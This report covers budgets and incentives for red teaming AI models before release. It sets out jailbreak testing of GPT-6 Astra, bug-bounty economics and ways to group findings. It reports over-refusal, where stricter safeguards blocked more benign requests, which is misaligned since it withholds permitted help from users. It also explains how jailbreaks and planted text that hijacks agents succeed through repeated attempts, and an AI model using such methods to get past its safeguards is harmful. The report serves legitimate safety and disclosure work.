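# Budgets and incentives for red teaming AI models before release

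## What red teaming before release involves, and why bug bounties are the usual model for it

Red teaming is adversarial testing of a system to find ways it fails or people can misuse it. The practice is common in the military and in computer security. Developers of large AI models adopted it because a capable language model can help with harmful requests as well as harmless ones unless safeguards prevent it. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them), monitoring accounts, and limiting who gets access. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

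Some jailbreaks work for only one request. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking, without being redesigned for each one. Each developer sets its own threshold for "most". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published account of how it tested its current flagship model, admits that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. OpenAI's stated aim is therefore to make them slow and expensive to find.

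Red teaming differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed list of test items with a score at the end. OpenAI ran both kinds of test on Astra, with the production classifiers switched off. For the fixed test it collected prompts that attacker programs had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Part of that gap comes from the way OpenAI built the test, as OpenAI acknowledges: prompts designed to beat old models will make old models look bad. (Half the prompts came from an attacker program that had supplied none of Astra's training data, which is some protection against the opposite worry, that Astra had simply learned the test.)

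In the other test, the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several turns. OpenAI scores the result against the attacker's budget. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of passing would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a hypothetical *p* of 1%, the model would pass 99% of the time against a single attempt, but only about 37% of the time against a hundred. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failure, which lowers the model's chance of passing, but they also waste many tries on the same dead end, which raises it. Still, the calculation shows why an excellent refusal rate on a fixed list can be little assurance against a persistent attacker.

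Red teaming resembles penetration testing more closely than it resembles a bug bounty. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to break into a network or an application within an agreed scope, and they succeed when they get access they should not have. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a guide from an industry body of AI developers, defines AI red teaming more broadly, as a structured process of probing for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. A red teamer may not need to break into anything, because she can look for harmful answers using the same text box as paying customers.

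### One model's path to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. The account that follows is mostly OpenAI's own.

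In OpenAI's internal testing of Astra, testers replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds (regression testing), tried systematic variations on them, and ran automated searches for new ones. Frontier Model Forum describes an early form of automated search that Google DeepMind tried on its Gopher model, in which one language model wrote test questions, the target model answered them, and a scoring model picked out the harmful answers. OpenAI's testers also had the advantage of seeing Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the company's confidential safeguard policies. One measured portion of the automated work used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, excluding the attackers' own computing. The developer pays for all of this and decides what to look for. The replayed jailbreaks showed no material regressions, but the searches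 found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws), and OpenAI added mitigations.

Outside testers bring skills and habits that staff lack. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022 and assembled 41 researchers and professionals from fields including chemistry, law and education. For Astra's jailbreak testing, it used four private red-teaming organisations, which combined human expertise with automated methods. OpenAI says that working with such testers over several launches lets them learn its policies and safeguards and refine their attacks. It gave them "grey-box" access through a special interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Developers normally pay such firms a fee, and here OpenAI also defined success, counting a jailbreak only if it unlocked behaviour that its policies forbid. OpenAI then measured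 how much of the model's ability survived the jailbreak.

None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met the criteria, a result that is hard to interpret because internal searches did find jailbreaks. The two results need not conflict. OpenAI may have fixed those jailbreaks before the firms tested the model, or the jailbreaks may not have met the criteria it set for the firms. But a reader who saw only the firms' result would overestimate how hard Astra was to break during testing.

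Fixes and retesting come next, though in practice they run alongside the search. Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4, illustrates why one pass is not enough. More than 20 specialists explored the raw model, and later more than 50 tested the product in weekly rounds with mitigations in place. The second group started with a list of known risks, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that it still found new ones. OpenAI put its mitigations for Astra back into testing against new and adapted attacks.

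The developer pays its engineers for the repairs, but the repairs can also make the model refuse users' legitimate requests. This is called over-refusal, and it is a common side effect of stricter safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, tested a configuration of Astra with safeguards on. That configuration refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it let through 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%.

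OpenAI makes the release decision internally. Its staff compile a confidential Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on it, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards suffice. In OpenAI's description, outside testers contribute evidence to this process but have no vote. On 1 September OpenAI said it believed the safeguards were good enough for release, and in the same post it said a new wave of red teaming was still under way.

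After launch, the company keeps testing the model and has a team responding to new jailbreaks around the clock. It also monitors accounts, which it can restrict or ban, and limits the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of vetted users. Thousands of strangers are now probing the model, invited or not, so the developer has to decide how to take reports from the well-meaning ones, as software companies had to long ago.

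### How a software bug bounty works

Suppose a customer of an online shop notices that one of its pages can show her other people's invoices. She could ignore the flaw, post about it on social media, or sell the information. The shop would rather she reported it, so it has a vulnerability disclosure policy, a page where it gives an address for reports, lists what outsiders may test, and promises not to sue people who follow the rules. The shop may also have a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published rules.

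The customer sends the shop a report with the steps that reproduce the problem. Somebody at the shop, or at a company that runs bounties on its behalf, triages the report by checking that the flaw is real and hasn't already been reported, then grading its severity. Leaked invoices expose personal data but not payment details, so the flaw is graded "high", for which the shop's price list offers $2,000. A programmer finds the place where the code doesn't check who is requesting the page, adds the check, and confirms that the fix works. The shop pays the customer, and some weeks later, with the flaw fixed, she publishes an account of it. Other shops then look for the same mistake in their own code.

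Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) write in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by 59 authors from universities, companies and research institutes, that bug bounties are attractive because they give people who find flaws a legal and worthwhile way to report them directly to the affected institution. They add that security researchers commonly give a vendor a limited time to respond before going public, though researchers differ on the details. Both sides therefore have leverage, since the vendor grades the flaw and sets the payment, while the finder can eventually publish. The vendor also pays only for success, so people who search and find nothing are not paid for their work.

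The same disclosure practices apply when an AI model finds the flaw. Irregular, a security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability for OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model discovered a serious flaw in a widely used open-source database. Irregular is disclosing such flaws to the relevant parties and withholding the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems people use.

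### How the idea reached AI

The idea of offering bounties for AI flaws predates the chatbots that made jailbreaks famous. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, recommended extensive red teaming and asked whether vendors should offer bounties for AI-specific exploits. It raised the possibility that governments or philanthropists might pay if vendors would not. It also asked what "patching" would mean for an AI system, and whether people should presume such systems vulnerable, in which case private disclosure might have little point.

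Two years later Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". They argued that people outside an AI company had too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems and no formal way to report them. Their list of things to settle first included how much to pay for problems of different severity, how to judge submissions, how to handle disclosure and deploy fixes, and how to avoid perverse incentives. They conceded that the analogy with software was imperfect, and doubted whether there were enough bounty hunters to provide strong assurance.

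Twitter ran an early bounty programme for algorithmic bias, mentioned in a footnote to *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026), a submission from HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations. A later experiment at DEF CON 32, the 2024 edition of a large hacker convention, dealt more directly with what counts as a bug in a model. The organisers report in *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* that they used the model card, a document that describes what a model should do, as the definition of correct behaviour. Participants earned money for showing a departure from the card, and had to support the claim with a dataset of test cases, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and a single bad answer is weak evidence.

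By the time OpenAI and Anthropic had started their own bounty programmes, official advice in Britain made the comparison with software. *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute thought such programmes could help against safeguard bypasses, just as disclosure helps secure ordinary software.

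Most of the industry has not got that far. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that people who find jailbreaks still have no safe and reliable way to report them, and want the AI industry to adopt the kind of system that security researchers have had for decades. Their case depends on the claim that a company which learns of a jailbreak can usually implement a fix. A large part of the difficulty is that "fix" may not mean the same thing for a jailbreak as it did for the online shop.

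### What the software model takes for granted

Software bounties work smoothly because the people running them can assume that defects are discrete, that the software's owner can patch them, and that their severity can be graded on a stable scale.

The shop's defect was one missing check in one place, so two customers who reported it would have found the same bug, and the shop would have paid once. A model has no such line of code to point to. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, vulnerabilities in a machine-learning model are often harder to identify precisely, even if they are easy to exploit, because data shapes the model, whereas a programmer's logic shapes ordinary software. If a tester rewords a jailbreak and it works again, she may have found a second flaw or only another way to trigger the first. The developer needs to know which before it can write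 a rule about duplicates, pay by the report, or treat a falling number of new reports as a reason to stop testing.

The 2018 report had already questioned the assumption that flaws can be patched. The shop's repair removed the flaw completely, and no honest customer noticed any change. Developers repair a model by training it further or adjusting a classifier, which may lower a jailbreak's success rate without bringing it to zero and may also make the model refuse more legitimate requests. How much to spend on searching and how much on repair and retesting depends on what a repair achieves, as does whether to pay for a report that nobody can act on. Brundage and colleagues thought a developer sometimes should pay for such a report, since accurate documentation of a weakness is useful to people who rely on the system.

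The customer and the shop could agree on a severity of "high" because software has published scales and because leaked invoices are about as harmful this year as last. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working with other companies to define a common rating system for jailbreaks. The harm a jailbreak can do also depends on the model. On a set of 226 realistic hacking challenges that Irregular ran, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so the same jailbreak prompt, if it fully bypassed the safeguards on both models, would give an attacker considerably more hacking ability with Astra. The severity grade determines how much a report is worth and which repair comes first. Before a launch, it also determines whether a finding is bad enough to hold the model back.

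## What research on software bug bounties has found

A bug bounty is a contest in which many people may look for the same flaw at their own expense, but the company pays only the first to report it. Before starting, a sensible hunter multiplies the prize by her chance of being first and compares the result with what her time is worth. This comparison helps explain why companies find bounties cheap and why hunters gradually stop taking part.

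### The contest for a single flaw

Take the online shop again, with invented numbers. Ten hunters each spend a week looking for the invoice flaw, each has a 20% chance of finding it, and the shop pays $2,000 to whoever reports it first. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The ten are equally likely to win, so each can expect 89% of $200, or about $179. More generally, with a prize *R*, *n* hunters and a chance *q* that any one of them finds the flaw, searching pays if

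*R* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ] / *n* > *c*

where *c* is what the search costs one hunter.

On average, two of the ten hunters will find the flaw, but the shop pays only one of them. An eleventh hunter raises the shop's chance of hearing about the flaw by only two percentage points. If the flaw would cost the shop $5,000, her search is worth about $107 to the shop. But she can expect to earn about $166, most of it at the expense of the other ten, so she might reasonably put in $150 of effort, which is more than her search is worth to the shop.

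Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, reason that slow repairs should discourage hunters, because others can keep finding an unrepaired flaw and submitting duplicate reports. In their data, however, repair time had no clear effect on the number of valid reports. They also report that public programmes on HackerOne engage on average 3.5 times as many hunters as private, invitation-only ones, but receive roughly ten times as many invalid reports. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, think that judging whether bounties are economically viable requires studying the incentives of both organisations and hunters.

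Unlike the hunters in the example, real ones are not interchangeable. If one knows databases well and another is good at login systems, they will seldom compete for the same flaw. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found some support for this in 35 public programmes on HackerOne. A programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many bugs. They conclude that hunters complement each other, and that a company should put its effort into recruiting new ones rather than keeping those who have already done well. The figure needs some caution because large and buggy products probably attract more hunters. It also depends on being able to tell whether two hunters found different bugs, which in software usually means bugs that needed different repairs.

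### Why hunters move on

Most of the 35 programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of opening, followed by a long decline. Maillart and colleagues estimate that the rate of discovery fell in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme that paid for ten flaws in its first week would pay for about four in its tenth week and between one and two in its hundredth. Some programmes did not follow this typical pattern. Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, and the Russian social network VKontakte's peaked months after launch.

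The decline is steeper for an individual hunter. Within one programme, the frequency with which hunters reached their *k*-th bug fell as *k*^−1.85, while their accumulated reward grew as *k*^1.40. Maillart and colleagues multiply the two to get an expected payoff that falls as *k*^−0.45, so the payoff at the tenth bug is about 35% of the payoff at the first. Later bugs earn more on average, but not enough to make up for their rarity. When the researchers counted a hunter's bugs across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly with each one, so a hunter who has used up her best ideas on one company does better to try them on another.

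*On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), a sceptical look at bug bounties by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how a professional might make money from them. She gets very good at finding a few kinds of critical bug, sets up scanners and alerts for new programmes, collects the bounties when a programme opens, and moves on.

It is less clear whether new programmes take hunters away from existing ones. In a regression on 1,212 monthly observations, Maillart and colleagues found that each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports in a month for every new programme launched that month. Sridhar and Ng, whose larger dataset included private programmes, found no statistically significant effect. They suspected that the earlier result reflected reverse causation, since companies may sign up when they see existing programmes doing well. But that would make launches coincide with more reports,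 so it can't explain the negative relationship. They also suggested, more plausibly, that private programmes have a steadier group of hunters who are less easily tempted away.

The two studies do agree that programmes receive fewer reports as they age. Sridhar and Ng estimate that a programme at the 75th percentile of age receives 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th, a large difference when the median programme received four. Neither study observed how many hours hunters spent searching, so the decline could mean that few flaws remain, or that many remain and people have stopped looking. Software companies also keep adding code, and Maillart and colleagues advise them to announce big updates to hunters because new code has new bugs. The decline is evidence of progress only if the software stays much the same and hunters keep searching.

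### Prices as a measure of security

Maillart and colleagues credit the computer scientist Stuart Schechter with the idea that a market for flaws can reveal how secure an organisation is. For example, if a shop offers $5,000 for any flaw that exposes invoices, and capable people know about the offer for a year without claiming it, the shop has some evidence that such a flaw would cost more than $5,000 to find. If the offer is $100 and somebody claims it on the first morning, the flaw probably cost little to find.

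Andy Ozment, another researcher in the economics of security, proposed running the market as an auction. The company starts with a low reward and raises it steadily until somebody reports a flaw. A hunter who has found one can wait for a higher reward, but another hunter may report it first. Suppose the reward starts at $1,000, rises by $100 a day, and attracts its first report on day 40. The company then knows that at least one person was willing to sell a flaw for $5,000, so an attacker with that much to spend is a realistic worry. Maillart and colleagues note that it is difficult to choose the starting reward and the daily increase when the company doesn't know how much work it takes to find a flaw or how many people are looking.

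An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence of security if hunters can sell flaws elsewhere. Brokers buy flaws, usually with a working exploit, and resell them to customers who want to use them. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, a study of Google's programme, say that brokers' offers tend to be orders of magnitude higher than bounties, but for a much narrower selection of bugs. For the bugs brokers want, a bounty therefore has to compete on something other than price, such as legality, speed of payment or public credit.

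Consistent with this account, Sridhar and Ng found that finance companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in other industries, and retailers about 1.4 fewer. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, had suggested a possible reason, that stolen bank accounts are easier to turn into money than stolen social media logins. The evidence is thin, since Sridhar and Ng say in their summary that the industry estimates fall short of the usual 5% significance level. They also suggest that banks may simply have better security and fewer bugs to find.

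A broker's price also depends on demand. It may rise because a phone has become harder to break into or because more people of interest to buyers have started using it, and only the first reason indicates better security. Such a price is possible only if the seller has something definite to sell, a flaw that works on every copy of the same version and keeps working until the vendor finds out and patches it.

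### What companies get for the money

The best-known cost estimate comes from *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), which covers the bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers over about three years. Chrome's programme cost about $580,000 for 501 bounties, and Firefox's cost $570,000 for 190. These bounties accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories over the period, and 24% of those in Firefox's.

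Each programme therefore cost about $190,000 a year. To match the bounty hunters, an engineer who cost that much would have had to find 167 vulnerabilities a year at Google, for Chrome, or 63 at Mozilla. Finifter and colleagues judged that both programmes compared well with hiring full-time researchers, and SecurityWeek reported their estimate as two to hundreds of times more cost-effective. Such a wide range suggests that the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the engineer.

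Chrome paid about $1,160 per bounty on average, while Firefox paid a fixed $3,000. Most of Chrome's payments were low, but a few could be very large. The comparison doesn't establish that variable rewards are better value than fixed ones, because the browsers also differed. Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to its architecture.

Bounties cost companies little partly because hunters are not paid when they find nothing. Most people who received a reward from either browser's programme received only one. Trail of Bits calculates from HackerOne data that even the top six earners averaged 1.17 bugs a month and $16,544 a year, and infers that they were probably security professionals with other jobs. A company could not rely on a bounty to secure somebody's attention for a month.

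Running a bounty programme also costs the company money. Sridhar and Ng cite an analysis that put the average annual cost of a public programme at $85,000, less than the cost of two software engineers in Britain, but the figure excluded platform subscriptions, programme management and the staff time spent sifting reports. A staff engineer can also redesign the part of a program that keeps producing the same mistake. And code review or internal testing might have found some of the flaws that hunters reported. Wang and colleagues regard whether they would have as a major open question, even for Google. Comparing bounties with salaries makes sense only because a bounty buys one identifiable flaw, which a patch then removes.

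### Whether higher rewards bring more reports

Economists measure the response to pay as an elasticity, which for bug bounties is the percentage change in the number of reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. Doubling the reward would double the number of reports if the elasticity were 1, and would add about a fifth if it were 0.2.

Sridhar and Ng, one of whom worked at HackerOne, estimated the elasticity of bug reports with respect to bounty size, using the company's records from August 2014 to January 2020 for programmes that had received more than 50,000 valid reports. They regressed each programme's monthly number of reports on the logarithm of its average bounty, along with its age, industry, revenue, fame and speed of repair. The elasticity for the median programme was between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that doubling the average bounty would bring in about half a report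 more each month. They infer that hunters care mostly about things other than money, such as experience and reputation, and that small companies can therefore benefit from bounties. A company's size and fame made almost no difference to the number of reports it received.

The true elasticity is probably larger than Sridhar and Ng estimated. They had no data on severity and say this probably led them to underestimate it. Severe bugs earn more and are harder to find, so a programme that pays for a few severe bugs will show a high average bounty and few reports. The researchers also tried to isolate the causal effects of new programmes and of repair time, but not of the bounty itself. If some companies raised their rewards because reports were declining, higher rewards would appear less effective than they were. Even their fuller model, which allowed for fixed differences between programmes,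 left about 60% of the variation in reports unexplained.

Google's experience is more informative because the date and size of the change are known. In July 2024 it raised the rewards in its main programme, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive systems (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while the maximum for the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July to December. They had data on 957 distinct bugs from 487 people in the main programme, and 367 bugs from two Google programmes that did not raise their rewards. They excluded bugs from special grants and live events, and stopped at the end of 2024 because AI tools and rival companies' reward increases make later data harder to interpret.

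| Kind of bug | Per month, before | Per month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High-merit report | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For Tier 0, the estimated elasticity was 7.24, with an interval from 2.2 to 32. The interval is very wide because Google received few Tier 0 bugs, about one every three months before and a little over three a month afterwards.

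Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of high-value bugs reported responds much more strongly to rewards than the number of bugs overall. This holds for two of their three measures of value, tier (which system the flaw is in) and merit (whether the report is of exceptional quality). For the third, severity (what an attacker could do with the flaw), the response was about as weak as for bugs overall. The higher rewards seem to have persuaded people to look in more sensitive places and write better reports, with much less effect on the number of severe flaws they found.

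To estimate how much of the change the rewards caused, Wang and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after July and measured the jump between them. Total bugs jumped by about ten a month, but the data were compatible with anything from a fall of eight to a rise of 28. Tier 0 bugs jumped by 2.3 a month, which was statistically significant. The two programmes with unchanged rewards had no significant change in any type of bug. When the researchers removed cloud products, which got their own programme that October, the increase in total bugs disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained.

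An elasticity of 0.2 makes extra bugs expensive, because the company also pays the higher rate for bugs it would have received anyway. Based on the averages in the table, Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 for 13 more bugs, or about $11,500 per additional bug, although the bugs were also generally better.

The number of new hunters joining each month stayed about the same. The improvement came from experienced participants who turned to more valuable targets and from a small group of unusually productive newcomers. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of hunter: professionals who seek out the highest rewards, and users who come across a bug and will report it for any reasonable reward. HackerOne's managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that the size of the reward matters to the best hunters but hardly to novices. If so, an average elasticity describes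 neither group well, and a company setting rewards needs to know which group it wants to attract. It also needs to be able to grade the reports it receives. Google could direct people towards Tier 0 because its staff could merge reports of the same underlying problem and assign each bug to a tier on a published list.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

The number of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs reported to Google tapered off in late 2025. Wang and colleagues think this may be because hunters had already found many of the available bugs, which would mean the programme had made Google's systems safer. But there is a long-running dispute about whether finding bugs significantly reduces the number left.

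Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued in the mid-2000s that it might not. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw in a widely used program. If she tells the vendor, the vendor publishes a patch, the patch alerts attackers to the flaw, and they break into the machines of people who are slow to install it. Call the cost of those intrusions *C*pub. If she keeps quiet, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. In that event the attacker exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost of *C*priv, and the public round of intrusions follows when the secret gets out. If *p* is the chance of rediscovery, telling the vendor reduces the expected harm only when

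*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If secret exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation (an invented ratio), *p* has to be above 80%, but if it does three times as much, *p* only has to be above 25%.

Rescorla estimated *p*, the chance that someone rediscovers a particular flaw, by assuming that people find flaws in random order. On that assumption, *p* can be no higher than the share of the program's flaws that people find during its lifetime. If the pool of flaws is finite and people are using it up, the rate of discovery should fall over time, and the shape of the decline indicates how large the pool was. Rescorla found no clear decline in any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. He also analyzed the ages of 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database, and the more optimistic fit gave a flaw a half-life of about two and a half years. Rescorla concluded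 that the pool was so large that an attacker was unlikely to rediscover a given flaw while the product was still in use.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) thought the data were too poor to support this conclusion. The database omitted many vulnerabilities, contained dates that could be months off, and did not record how many people were searching. Ozment instead worked out when each flaw had entered the code of the operating system OpenBSD 2.2 and when it was found. Two of the models he tried fitted acceptably, and both indicated that the pool of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. He acknowledged that a model without depletion might fit as well. The following year, he and Schechter repeated the analysis with more data and found that depletion began later and was slower than he had first estimated, although reports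 of flaws in OpenBSD's old code were still declining.

On this evidence, Rescorla was too pessimistic about OpenBSD. But OpenBSD is only one product, and its old code was unusually suitable for the test because models of this kind require software that changes only through repairs. Most companies keep adding features. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment later criticized most work in the field, mainly for treating each discovery as independent of the others. In practice, someone invents a new technique and several people use it to find a batch of similar flaws.

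The assumption that bugs are found in random order was also the weak point in Rescorla's estimate of how often they are rediscovered. On a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that the extent of independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. Ozment used Microsoft's patch announcements to make a rough case that different people often find the same vulnerability within a fairly short time. *Taking Stock* (2017), from Harvard's Belfer Center, reported that there was still little academic work on the subject.

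*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a set of Black Hat conference slides by Lillian Ablon of the RAND Corporation, gives a much-cited estimate of how often privately held flaws are found by somebody else. About 5.7% were found each year, and the flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. If the annual rate were constant, somebody else would find about a third of them over that lifetime. That share would be high enough to meet Rescorla's condition for telling the vendor if secret exploitation were three times as harmful as public exploitation, but would fall well short if it were a quarter as harmful. Ablon warned that the percentage depends heavily on the length of time examined.

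Bounties may work differently for easy and difficult flaws. Lemos (2015), in *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say*, reported that economists and policy researchers at MIT, Harvard, Facebook and HackerOne had concluded that paying for private reports works best for using up the easy-to-find flaws. This would fit the burst of discoveries at the start of a programme. It would also fit the RAND figure if privately held flaws tend to be the difficult ones.

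Rescorla's argument is weaker for a company that runs its software on its own servers, as the online shop does. The shop can repair the flaw for everybody at once without giving attackers a patch to study, so *C*pub is close to zero and even a small chance of rediscovery justifies the repair. The rediscovery rate still affects the value of the bounty. If attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws as hunters, the shop pays for repairs that prevent few break-ins. Each repair prevents more harm when attackers are very likely to find the same flaws, but hunters then also keep duplicating each other's finds, and much of their effort goes unpaid.

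To calculate any of these rates, researchers have to decide when two people have found the same flaw. In software, a workable test is whether one patch would have fixed what both people found.

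## Deciding what counts as one finding and what a fix is worth

A finding is one reported failure, with enough evidence for somebody else to reproduce it. For the online shop, the evidence was a short list of steps that exposed another customer's invoice every time. A language model, though, may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, because it chooses its words partly at random. Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that at a temperature of 1.0, models flipped between refusing and complying with the same prompt at an average rate of 19.4%. Even at zero, which should make a model's answers nearly deterministic, the rate was 7.8%. Testing each prompt only once put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category.

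Rewording makes findings even harder to count. A tester can turn one working jailbreak into a hundred in a day by changing the names, language or tone. Engineers have to infer from the model's behaviour whether two prompts exploit the same weakness, because the cause lies in the model's training rather than in a line of code.

### Grouping findings by what fixes them

Even in software, it can be unclear whether two reports describe one flaw or two. The CVE Program, which assigns reference numbers to publicly known software flaws, used to decide by the type of flaw. Its draft *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed asking instead whether the flaws were independently fixable. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an organisation that assigns numbers should give separate ones to independently fixable flaws, and a single number if it isn't sure. It can merge or split the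 entries later.

A developer can group model failures in much the same way. A failure class is a group of findings that share a cause, so that one fix should remove them all. But one big retraining run might suppress hundreds of jailbreaks even if they don't belong to one class, and many fixes only lower a jailbreak's success rate. The developer therefore needs to make a narrow fix based on some of the findings, then measure how the success rates of the held-back findings change.

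Suppose a tester reports prompt A, which gets a model to give forbidden help. The triager runs it 50 times in fresh conversations and counts the successes. She then tries variants, changing either the subject or the framing but not both. Engineers adjust a classifier using only prompt A, and she runs all the prompts again. The results below are invented.

| Prompt | Successes before the fix | Successes after |
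|---|---|---|
| A, the original report | 30 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| B, a rewording of A | 24 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| C, A's framing with another subject | 27 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| D, A's subject with another framing | 22 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

Prompts A, B and C belong to one class and D to another, although D asks for the same thing as A. The triager also has to run harmless prompts through the repaired system, because a classifier that blocked everything would make all four prompts look like one class.

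She often has to group reports before anyone has built a fix, and then it is best to group them by which safeguard failed. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated system for attacking and repairing models, sorts failures this way. In the training it studies, a reward model scores the main model's answers, and the main model learns from those scores. If the reward model scores a harmful answer too highly but the main model would not give that answer, the system repairs the reward model. If the main model gives a harmful answer and the reward model correctly gives it a low score, the system repairs the main model. If both fail, it repairs both. Each class is very broad and can include many different jailbreaks, but an engineer can use the classes to decide where to start.

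The developer also needs a reproduction threshold, the success rate below which it will not accept a report. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March with a threshold of 50% for one kind of report, in which text planted by an outsider hijacks an AI agent (a program that acts on a user's behalf). The developer has to set the number of attempts along with the threshold. If the triager makes ten attempts and requires at least five successes, a prompt that works 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of being accepted, and one that works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of being rejected. With 50 attempts and at least 25 successes required, those error rates fall to about 0.2% and 6%.

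Each of these results applies only to a particular model under particular conditions, so the report should record the model version, the date, the temperature, any standing instructions and tools, which safeguards were on, the full conversation, and the number of attempts and successes. Otherwise, when a prompt stops working, nobody can tell whether a fix worked or the triager used a different setting. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 systems for reporting flaws and identifies information collection as one of five recurring design problems. Its own form has different questions for different kinds of flaw and produces a machine-readable report that can go to several developers. OpenAI, which runs a separate bounty for security flaws, says that a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a bug and see when an attacker could exploit it, according to Help Net Security's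 *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

### Hard cases

If a prompt works one time in fifty, a triager who tries it ten times will see only refusals 82% of the time and will probably close the report. *The Instability of Safety* recommends a minimum of three samples for benchmarks, but three samples would expose this failure only 6% of the time. An attacker who makes 150 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

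A 50% threshold would exclude this prompt, and whether that is sensible depends on whether the attacker can retry. Someone jailbreaking a model from his own account can repeat the prompt until it works, so a 2% success rate may be nearly as useful to him as 50%, although the refusals he gets leave a trail that account monitoring might pick up, and he has to recognise the good answer when it comes. Someone who plants text to hijack other people's agents may get only one attempt per victim, but if 10,000 agents read the text, a 2% success rate still gives him 200 victims. OpenAI's threshold is best understood as a way to keep triage affordable, since it excludes lucky accidents and makes reports quick to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. For failures with serious consequences, a developer could accept a much lower rate if the tester shows, for example, four successes in 200 attempts.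 Verifying such a rate is cheap for a chat answer but expensive for an agent task that takes hours.

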